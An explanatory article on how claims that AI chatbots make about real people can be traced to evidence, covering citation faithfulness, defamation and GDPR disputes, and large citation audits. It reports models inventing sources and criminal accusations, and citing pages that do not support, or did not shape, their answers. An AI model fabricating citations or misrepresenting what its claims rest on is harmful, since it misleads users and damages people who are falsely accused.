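# Tracing What AI Models Say About Real People to Its Evidence

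## What it takes to trace a claim about a person

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up other people, including job applicants, landlords and surgeons. The chatbots answer in fluent prose, sometimes with links. Tracing a claim in an answer means finding out what it was based on. A claim is traceable if a reader can find and check the evidence for it, and if the claim was actually based on that evidence. The second condition is much harder to establish.

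### Context and weights

A model can draw a fact about someone from its weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Much of what the training text contained is spread across them, with no readable record of which document it came from. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on linking model output to evidence and found 126 approaches that work from external documents and 25 that work from the weights.

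The usual way to put documents into the context is retrieval-augmented generation, also called retrieval grounding. If a user wants to know about a dentist named Ana Reyl, an invented person, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The user asks, "Has the dentist Ana Reyl ever been disciplined?"
2. The model decides whether a search would help and, if so, writes one or more search queries. OpenAI's documentation for developers notes that the model can choose not to search.
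3. A search engine returns pages or passages. Research set-ups often use a fixed collection instead of the live web: Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, cut their documents into passages of about 100 tokens (word fragments) and took the five that best matched the words of each question.
4. The software places those passages in the prompt, often with numbers and an instruction to answer only from them.
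5. The model writes the answer and attaches markers that tie stretches of it to particular passages.

A citation marker consists only of a span of text and an address. For example, Google's documentation gives a sample two-sentence answer to a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One annotation links characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page, and another links characters 57 to 124 to a page of UEFA, the European football body.

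Schreieder and colleagues point out that a standard retrieval pipeline does not produce the markers by itself. Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. The markers can also leave out pages that shaped the answer. In OpenAI's system, the inline links show only the most relevant references, while a separate field gives the often longer list of every address the model consulted.

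Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, warns that a model given the right passages may still answer from its training data. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested when this happens with names. They took 995 widely viewed public figures and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. They asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, with "cannot determine" as an option. When the text contradicted the celebrity's biography (a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, say), no model ever picked the celebrity's label. When the text gave no such details, only that the person had joined a community choir, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for a made-up name, the celebrity's age bracket 14.9 points more often and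 the country 6.8 points more often.

Of those labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity and none had any support in the text, so a fact-checker with an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them. Adding one sentence saying that the person might share a name with someone famous but was not that celebrity removed the effect, though it made gender labelling somewhat worse. These tasks involved labelling very short texts, which is quite different from asking a chatbot an open question. Still, the finding shows that the problem arises when a text lacks information about a person, rather than when it contradicts what the model has learned, and a search will find no relevant information about most private people.

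### Five questions about a sourced claim

Suppose the chatbot answers, "The state dental board suspended Ana Reyl in 2019," and adds a link. Five things can be wrong with that link, and they are independent enough to need separate questions:

- **Existence:** does the source exist?
- **Support:** does it contain this claim?
- **Identity:** is it about this person?
- **Fitness:** is it a fit source for a claim of this kind?
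- **Reliance:** did the model rely on it?

The answer fails on existence if it cites a fabricated source, such as "Dental Board Order 19-447" when the board never issued an order with that number. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, regard such references as relatively easy to spot and associate them mainly with models that have no search component, such as early versions of ChatGPT. Software can rule them out. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, guarantees "valid pointers" because the program extracts the cited text from the supplied documents. This guarantees only that the passage is in the file. It does not guarantee coverage, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation, because some may lack one.

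Order 19-447 might instead be real and concern the right Ana Reyl, but record a complaint that the board dismissed. The answer's claim is then misattributed, because the cited source does not contain it. When the source exists and does contain the claim, the answer has citation support, which is what most published citation scores measure. Researchers usually check for support with a trained classifier or a judge model, a second language model used to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. The claim that the passage must support is not always clear. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the words next to a citation marker from the underlying claim. For example, a citation after the word "tallest" may stand for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Support can also be partial, as when an undated order suspending Reyl supports "suspended" but not "2019".

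Namesake errors, in which the source describes a different person with the same name, are harder to notice. The order exists, and it suspends a dentist called Ana Reyl in 2019, but that Ana Reyl practises in another part of the state. The name, the verb and the year all match, so a judge model that compares only the sentence and the passage can't detect the error. Avoiding it takes information from outside the passage. The system in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) identifies each politician by full name, birth year, nationality and known offices before any search begins. Politicians have offices on record, but the person asking about Reyl may have only a surname and the address of a surgery.

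An anonymous comment on a review site, "Reyl got suspended in 2019, avoid," exists, contains the claim and is about her, but it fails on fitness. The best-known working standard for fitness is Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, which requires editors to remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without waiting for discussion, if it is unsourced or poorly sourced. Fitness depends on the claim as well as the source, so the same review site would be fine as a source for Reyl's opening hours. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticises earlier measurements on similar grounds, because they scored the quality of sources and the support for answers in isolation and ignored how both depend on what the user asked for.

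Reliance can fail even when everything visible is correct. Suppose the link leads to the board's own order, about the right Reyl, with a suspension in 2019, but the model produced its sentence from something else, perhaps a news story in its training data or a gossip thread among the other search results, and attached the order because it matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany already has "Berlin" in its weights, finds a retrieved document that agrees, and cites it. Its output is identical to that of a model that read the answer in the document.

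### Support and faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one where the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim. Reading the answer and the source side by side can't establish whether the source caused the claim.

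An experimenter can partly settle whether an answer came from the document by changing the document. The experimenter edits the board's order to give 2016, including in its titles, and asks the model again. Whether the answer changes from 2019 to 2016 shows whether it came from the order. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested six small open models with this kind of substitution and found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, those claims had citations about as often as claims that came from the passages.

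Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage that agrees with a claim lacks confirmatory power if it did not produce the claim. That seems too strong for a reader who only wants to know whether the suspension happened, because a board's order establishes that however the model produced its answer. Whether the model relied on the page matters more to Reyl. If the board annuls its decision and amends the page, an answer based on the page should change too, while an answer from the model's weights may stay the same.

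If a model cites whichever text most closely matches its answer, it may cite a bad source for the next answer. In a test by Khan and Bhuyan, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available to it.

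A claim is traceable when it meets the tests of existence, support, identity and reliance. Fitness is separate, because a claim can be traceable to a worthless page. All five are also distinct from whether the claim is true. Accordingly, *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether it cites the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

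### Which method answers which question

Citations show a reader where to check existence, support, identity and fitness, but someone still has to do the checking. Citations cannot establish reliance, and Wallat and colleagues class those that a system adds after the answer is complete as unfaithful by design.

Retrieval grounding establishes existence for the passages in the prompt. It also makes reliance possible but doesn't ensure it, though the kind of edit described above can test for it. Support still depends on what the model writes, and identity and fitness depend largely on what the search returns. A search for "Ana Reyl dentist suspended" can return pages about any dentist with that name, from any kind of site.

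When a claim comes from a model's weights, training-data attribution estimates which training documents the model relied on to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this contributive attribution and contrasts it with corroborative attribution, the search for a source that agrees with the output. The two can identify different documents. A page that confirms Reyl's suspension may never have been in the training data, and the documents that an influence method ranks highest may have nothing to do with her.

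A model can express uncertainty by attaching a degree of confidence to a claim or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know." Stated uncertainty doesn't point to a source, so it answers none of the five questions, but it can warn readers, especially when no source is available or when two people might fit the name. A stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence turn out to be right.

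### Why individuals are a hard case

Earlier research, which Abbas and colleagues take as background, found that language models' memory works well for popular subjects and fails for rare ones. Almost everybody is a rare subject, because most people leave little text behind. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) measured what models generate from a name. Across eight models, the strength of the associations reliably separated famous people from invented ones. For ordinary residents of the European Union, GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 60% accuracy or better on 11 of 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

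Several of those features can be guessed from a name and a region. Staufer and Morehouse stress that the model also got less common traits right, such as blue eyes, when brown is the most common eye colour worldwide. But blue eyes are more common among Europeans, so this is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. A disciplinary record, however, can't be guessed from a name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) says that models tend to blur rarely mentioned people into groups, and may invent attributes when the context gives too little to tell them apart.

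People also share names, and a model's claims tend to describe the better-documented person. Wang and Song found that models fill gaps in a stranger's biography with details from a famous person's, which requires only a shared name and a text with little detail. If two obscure dentists share a name, the model's weights and a search may both lack the information to tell them apart, and a user who has never heard of the other dentist has no reason to suspect a mix-up.

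When a model gets the boiling point of a solvent wrong, the person harmed is usually the one who asked, and they may discover the error. A false claim that Reyl was suspended harms her even though she is not in the conversation. She cannot object to it, and she may learn of it only when a patient cancels. Some people in her position have complained to regulators or gone to court.

As evidence on tracing, those disputes document particular false claims and the harm alleged, but they don't show how common such claims are. Audits provide rates by checking large numbers of answers against the pages they cite, but they mostly measure whether those pages support the answers. Controlled experiments can test what an answer relied on by altering the documents or the model and observing how the answer changes, though they usually involve smaller models and simpler questions than the public uses. Theoretical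 work examines how well a model could detect its own errors on facts that appear once or twice in its training data. Training experiments test whether a model can learn to give sources without learning to invent them, and user studies measure whether people open the links.

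## Disputes over false claims about named people

People who find a false claim about themselves in a chatbot's answer can contest it in two main ways. In the United States they can sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In Europe they can also complain to a data-protection authority, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

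Few people have sued over false claims that AI models made about them. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows the American suits on a blog hosted by the magazine *Reason*, counted the eighth and ninth in June 2026, in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*. To sue, a person must discover the claim, keep a copy and show that somebody else read it, which favours well-known people with money for lawyers. The number of suits therefore does not show how common the errors are. But court papers record how a false claim harmed someone and how the company reacted, which researchers rarely get to see. The facts in the two fullest American rulings, Starbuck v. Google and Keene v. Google, are only allegations, because both rulings decide a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would support a legal claim.

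### Sources that never existed

The best-known early case never reached a court. In 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT named Jonathan Turley of George Washington University, but placed him at the wrong university and cited a March 2018 *Washington Post* article about a student's complaint after a class trip to Alaska. There was no such article, trip or complaint. The ordinary version of ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so both the accusation and the citation came from the model's weights. A quick search of the newspaper's archive would have shown that the article didn't exist, but an exact date and a well-known newspaper make a search seem unnecessary.

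Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced in the preceding ten weeks. His complaint alleges that the tools were still inventing sources for false claims about him, including that he had committed rape, had a criminal record and an ex-wife, and was in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google does not contend that the statements are true, but nobody has yet proved that the tools showed them to other people, or how the tools came to produce them.

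The invented sources may affect the outcome. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Courts accept indirect evidence of this, including evidence that the defendant made the story up, so Adams counted the allegation of fabricated sources in Starbuck's favour. Fabrication is strong evidence against a reporter, who knows when a document is imaginary, but much weaker against a company whose program assembled a plausible reference without any employee choosing to. The plaintiff must ultimately prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with malice. Starbuck may do better with two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The court has not seen the letters and does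 not know which falsehoods they listed.

Two of Starbuck's other allegations rest on AI output about the tools themselves. He reports that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to distrust the AI on every subject except these. Adams let both allegations stand because a Delaware court at this stage asks what is possible rather than what is probable. The AI's statements are very weak evidence, since a chatbot's claims about its own audience or design need a source just as much as its claims about Starbuck's criminal record. The exact user count is no more reassuring than the exact date on the newspaper article in Turley's case.

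Senator Marsha Blackburn made a similar complaint in 2025 about Gemma, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. She said it produced defamatory claims and fabricated links to news stories, and Google pulled the model (Abdullahi and Alleyne, *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim*, 2025). A system that can cite only pages it has retrieved would not produce such links, but it could still make the errors in the next group of cases, where the links worked.

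### Real pages that do not make the claim

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he gathered evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, and the television series *Black Bird* later dramatised the story. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, falsely described him as serving life without parole when people searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth". He alleges that one version gave the murder of three women as the reason, and that another search, "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", produced a summary placing him in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

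In Keene's defamation suit against Google, each of the four overviews at issue cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. This account comes from Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling of 14 September 2026, which Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length. Citing the amended complaint, Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one overview included the words "according to Wikipedia". Durkin allowed the suit to proceed on three of the overviews, but not on the one that described Keene as convicted of drug trafficking, which is close to what he pleaded guilty to.

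A life sentence and several dead women sound like Hall's story, not Keene's, so the overview may have attributed facts about Hall to Keene, who appears in the same account. Because the two men have different names, a check for namesakes would have missed the mistake, but comparing the overview with the linked page would have caught it.

The Munich case concerns companies, but the judges there dealt more directly with the missing support. Two related publishers say that in January 2026, a search for one of their names with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", produced a Google AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, demands from debt collectors, and a habit of changing names. A second overview, six days later, added unexpected invoices after phone calls that many customers could not remember. The publishers say that both overviews cited a law firm's warning notice.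 On 28 May LG München I (2026), the city's regional court, prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court found that the AI had mixed in facts about other, genuinely dubious companies, and that none of the linked pages connected those companies with the publishers. At least one of the other companies has a similar name, so this was a namesake error as well as a misattributed claim.

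Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this lenient rule to overviews. It regarded an overview as Google's own statement because an overview affirms or denies, rearranges its material and contains assertions that are not in the linked pages. The rule was also based on the assumption that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and the court saw no such need for a summary above the results.

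The court's argument about redress is the most relevant to tracing. When a search engine links to a libellous page, the injured person can sue whoever wrote the page. In this case, the claims did not appear on the linked pages, so the court reasoned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would in effect have had nobody to sue. This reasoning applies only to misattributed claims. If an overview accurately repeated a false accusation from a linked page, the injured person could still sue the page's author, and Google's comparison with ordinary search results would be much stronger.

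Google told The Decoder that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", and that they sometimes miss context, as ordinary search results do. This explanation does little to answer the finding that none of the linked pages contained the claims. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that the company announced an appeal in June and described the errors as specific and narrow. The ruling is provisional because the court issued it in injunction proceedings. An appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

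Other German courts have mostly ruled similarly. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Berlin court reportedly disagreed in early June 2026 and treated overviews as a form of search output, though the report comes from Aveliq, a minor website.

Some American plaintiffs allege a subtler distortion, in which an AI summary overstates what published documents say. Volokh counted two such suits in June 2026, and Reason (2026) calls this a common sort of claim against newspapers. One suit involves Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with securities fraud and with failing to register securities. A court had granted the regulator judgment without trial on the registration charges only. A summary that confused the two sets of charges would be wrong even though it cited the right document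 about the right man. Volokh contrasts these suits with Battle v. Microsoft, in which the AI allegedly merged unrelated documents about two people with similar names.

### Claims with no source at all

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI, both about claims that came with no link to check. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of responding that it lacked the information. noyb did not name the complainant, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

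The second dispute concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and had received a 21-year sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the murders. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) adds that the gap between the boys' ages was close to the real one. These details would make the story more convincing to a neighbour, but they don't prove that the model had information about his family, since the name suggests Norway and Trondheim is one of its largest cities. noyb identifies no source document for either the true details or the false ones.

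Three provisions of the GDPR matter here:

- **Article 5(1)(d)** requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
- **Article 16** gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- **Article 15(1)(g)** lets people ask where data about them came from. If the company did not collect the data from them, it must give any available information about the source.

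Schrems asked OpenAI for his data and its sources. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that the company disclosed nothing about either and concludes, in noyb's own words, that OpenAI "cannot say where the data comes from". OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June 2024, but it still seemed incomplete, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

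The dispute may depend largely on what "available" means. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argues that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. With such records, OpenAI could tell Schrems which training documents mention him, but not which of them, if any, led to the wrong date, because a model can produce a date that no document contains. Sources are easier to identify when an answer is built on a web search, because the software can list the pages it gave the model. A company could hardly call that list unavailable.

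Whether an invented statement is personal data can also be disputed. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a murder story that includes Holmen's full name certainly relates to him. That the story is false does not seem to matter, since a right to correct inaccurate personal data would be pointless if only true statements counted.

The difficulty is locating the data. Unlike a wrong date in a hospital file, which exists before anyone asks for it, the story about Holmen may not have existed anywhere until the model generated it. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a model's weights do not store personal data, although its output may contain some. On that view, Holmen could have the conversation deleted but might have no claim to a change in the model. noyb asks for both. The argument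 about the output looks strong. Whether the law applies to the weights is much less certain, and that matters more to Holmen because the next user will get a newly generated answer.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. Austria's authority first tried conciliation, then found in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending late that year. noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably "pro forma" and took no real decisions about the model. But Ireland became the lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, twenty months after it was filed.

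### Disclaimers and the duty to check

AI companies warn users that answers may contain mistakes. In defamation suits, they have argued that a reader who has seen the warning cannot reasonably take an answer as fact. OpenAI won with this argument in Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT described a radio host, Mark Walters, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts, but the court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken it as fact.

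The journalist's position was unusual, however. He had already received what he called "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and in the same exchange had received replies stating that ChatGPT could not do what he asked.

Durkin distinguished Keene's case on this point. Somebody who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants a fact and may not think of the result as AI output. Google also argued that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin answered that readers would have to open the article to notice the contradiction, and that an overview that cites a source gives them little reason to do so. By this reasoning, quoted in Reason, a false claim is more damaging with a wrong citation than with none, because the link makes the claim look already checked. The strength of the argument depends on how often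 people open such links, which user studies could measure.

Neither Durkin nor Adams has ruled on the warnings. Keene says his lawyer's test searches showed no warnings. Adams declined to assume what wording Starbuck's readers had seen, and noted that the Georgia court ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony.

In Munich, Google told the court that users generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges replied that the overviews made sense on their own and gave no sign that their content was unreliable. They compared the overviews to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the full article. According to The Decoder, they also said there would be little benefit in offering overviews if everyone knew they were unreliable.

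A warning matters even less under the GDPR than in defamation law. Defamation depends on what a reader would have understood, while Article 5(1)(d) concerns whether the data is accurate and what the company did about it. noyb therefore treats OpenAI's own warning that output may not always be accurate as, in essence, an admission that the model cannot comply. In remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb's lawyer dismissed the notice under the chat window as "a tiny disclaimer". A blanket warning also gives readers no way to tell which sentences are wrong, because it accompanies true and false ones alike.

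### Costs and corrections

The filings contain some evidence of the harm false claims cause, but its quality is uneven. Starbuck describes fear for his family's safety and says that two people approached him about accusations they had read. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google after an overview allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general's suit was against other firms, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Wolf River reports cancelled contracts and puts its damages at $110–210 million, according to the Daily Journal. A court can verify a cancelled contract, but the sums that plaintiffs demand are much weaker evidence. Keene's amended complaint, for example, gives a minimum of $2.5 million on one page and what appears to be $250 million on another, according to Bot Mutiny.

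Getting a claim corrected has proved difficult even when the company agrees that it is false. Keene says that Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025 and blamed its AI. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an overview again said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, and that in September another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He could not fix the problem by correcting the Wikipedia page, because it was already accurate. Pressure on one company also does not change another company's model. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) recalls that Starbuck had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he was at the Capitol riot. By his account, Google's tools repeated the same falsehood that August.

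OpenAI told Schrems that it could block his name in prompts, but only by blocking everything about him. That might be acceptable for Holmen, about whom the public has no need to know anything, but for a public figure it would suppress true information along with the false. noyb instead wants OpenAI to fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples until it answers correctly about Holmen. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb accepts that ChatGPT's newer web search may make the murder story less likely to recur, but warns that the false information may still be in the training data. If ChatGPT invented the story, it was probably never in that data, and deleting documents would not remove it.

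The Munich publishers eventually got a more precise correction. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still returned much the same accusations. According to LG München I, by the time of the judgment new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Wang and Song used a similar single sentence to stop models from attributing a celebrity's biography to strangers. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because nothing prevented the algorithms from generating the old text again and Google had not promised to pay a penalty if they did. Under the injunction, each repetition can cost Google up to €250,000.

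## Audits: do the cited pages support the answers?

James Keene alleges that four AI Overviews linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain what they claimed about him. A lawsuit can establish that this happened to him. To estimate how often it happens, auditors put a large set of questions to a chatbot, collect the pages it cites and check whether each page contains the claim attached to it. This tests whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the model relied on the page.

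### Recall and precision

Auditors mostly use two measures, both adapted from research on search engines. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose a chatbot writes a four-sentence biography of the invented dentist Ana Reyl, with six citations:

| Sentence | Cited pages |
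|---|---|
| Ana Reyl qualified in 2004. | The state licence register, which gives that year |
| She opened her own practice in 2011. | The practice's website, which gives that year; a newspaper profile, which does not mention the opening |
| The state dental board suspended her in 2019 for poor record-keeping. | The board's order, which gives the suspension and the year; the hearing notice, which gives the charge; a page on the board's procedures, which does not mention her |
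| She reopened the practice in 2020. | None |

The order and the hearing notice together fully support the sentence about the suspension. The sentence about the reopening has no citation, so it counts as unsupported. Recall is therefore 3/4, or 75%. Two of the six citations, the newspaper profile and the procedures page, support nothing, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

A stricter auditor might accept a citation only if it supports the whole sentence by itself. The order and the hearing notice would then fail, and precision for the same biography would drop to 2/6, or 33%. An auditor who scores whole answers would mark the biography as not fully supported. All of these scores could stay the same even if the order concerned a different dentist called Ana Reyl.

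The basic measures for these audits date from 2021 to 2023. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues developed AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources", a yes-or-no judgment of whether a given source supports a statement. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited the first search engines that wrote their own answers. *Verified Misguidance* cites their finding that only 51.5% of cited statements had full support. The same year Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. The systems tested then are long out of date, but later audits still use versions of these measures.

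### How software decides whether a page supports a sentence

Checking several hundred thousand web pages by hand is impractical, so most auditors use software. ALCE used an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. It counted a sentence as supported if the model predicted that the sentence followed from the cited passage. These models handle paraphrase reasonably well but have more trouble with long pages, arithmetic, and sentences that begin with "She" and rely on the previous sentence to identify the person.

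Newer audits give a judge model written instructions, the sentence and the cited page. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* first classifies the sentence's main claim as supported by the page, distorted, or absent from the page. It then labels a distorted claim "amplified" if the claim has lost its qualifications, or else "contradicted" or "misattributed". It labels an absent claim "fabricated", even though the page itself is real.

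To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample and compare those labels with the judge's. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For *Verified Misguidance*, three annotators labelled 200 citations. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and it matched their majority verdict 90.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.858. That is a real improvement on the 0.525 the paper reports for ALCE's entailment model. However, 200 is a small sample for an audit of this size, and the researchers deliberately included extra examples of the rare labels, so the agreement rate on ordinary citations could differ.

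High agreement also cannot reveal a problem with the instructions. In one published example, the question was what share of people infected with Covid-19 had no significant illness. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The study gave this its lowest score, "fabricated", because the figure is not on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of about 99.4%. An auditor may reasonably want models to label their own calculations, but this citation served its purpose because a reader could use the page to check the claim.

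For claims about people, wrongly passing a citation matters more than wrongly rejecting one. The judge's instructions are to concentrate on the sentence's main claim and treat incidental details as secondary, but the damaging part of a sentence about a person is often a subordinate clause. In the sentence "Reyl, whom the board suspended for stealing from patients, now teaches at the state university", a judge could easily take the teaching post as the main claim, find it on the university's website and pass the citation, even if the page doesn't mention the suspension.

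### CITETRACE

*Verified Misguidance* is the largest of the recent audits. The researchers built its dataset, CITETRACE, from 11,200 question titles, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The subjects include law, medicine, cooking and bicycle repair. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The answers contained about 1.27 million pairs of a sentence and a page cited for it. The researchers were able to download 58.3% of the distinct pages, and after discarding code fragments and other unusable text, they had 761,495 pairs to score.

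In this audit, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, the researchers' term for whether a sentence reflects the page it cites. In most of these cases, 24.5% of all citations, the page did not contain the claim at all. One answer comparing two image-recognition systems gave correct technical details of the older system but cited a beginner's tutorial that mentions none of them. Checking only whether the answer was correct would have missed this error.

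The 30.6% failure rate excludes two kinds of distortion. Amplified claims made up 7.1% of citations and contradicted claims 1.1%, but both count as passes, on the reasoning that the source contains the claim in some form. So if the model wrote that the board had suspended Reyl and cited an order clearing her, the citation would pass. An overview that turned Sergii Grybniak's fraud charge into a finding of fraud would probably count as "amplified" and pass too. Counting every departure from the page raises the failure rate to 38.8%.

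The researchers also scored whether each source was suitable, using a table that crosses the subject with the type of publisher. A medical blog gets one point out of five and a government health agency gets five. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, with a rate of 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% elsewhere. Pages failed a third check, on whether their purpose suited the question, in only 5.1% of cases. Ratings by one hundred specialists agreed closely with the table, but it has no row for claims about people. Entertainment falls under "everyday" subjects, where a personal blog scores four out of five, so a gossip blog about an actor's arrest could easily pass. Under Wikipedia's policy on living persons, editors should immediately delete a claim with that sourcing.

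Models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to fail more often on fidelity. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources, 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on fidelity in only 12.3% of cases, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, many of them blogs.

Some of that contrast may come from how the researchers extracted the sentences. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity return citation markers in the text, so the researchers scored the two sentences before each marker, which may include material the citation was never meant to cover. For Anthropic, they scored a field called `cited_text`. In Anthropic's Citations feature, the software copies that field from the source. If web search does the same, the judge was comparing each page with an excerpt from it, and Claude's low failure rate would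 be very weak evidence that the cited pages support its answers. One published example is consistent with this. The sentence scored for Claude Haiku, about exercising after giving blood, repeats a fitness company's blog almost word for word.

The trade-off remains when the Claude models are excluded. Among the other eight, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro has the lowest rate of fidelity failures, 18.0%, and the second-highest rate of unsuitable sources. GPT-5 mini has the highest rate of fidelity failures and the second-lowest rate of unsuitable sources. Nobody yet knows why, but official documents may be harder to summarise than blog posts, or the models that cite them more often may do more of their own calculation, as GPT-5 did with the Covid figures.

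According to the abstract, differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality, but this range covers only variance among the ten models' average scores. Differences between companies account for 88% of that variance in fidelity and 96% in suitability, and the rest is between two models from the same company. Individual citations vary for many other reasons. The paper estimates that the model that produced a citation accounts for about 9% of the variation in fidelity and 4% in suitability across individual citations.

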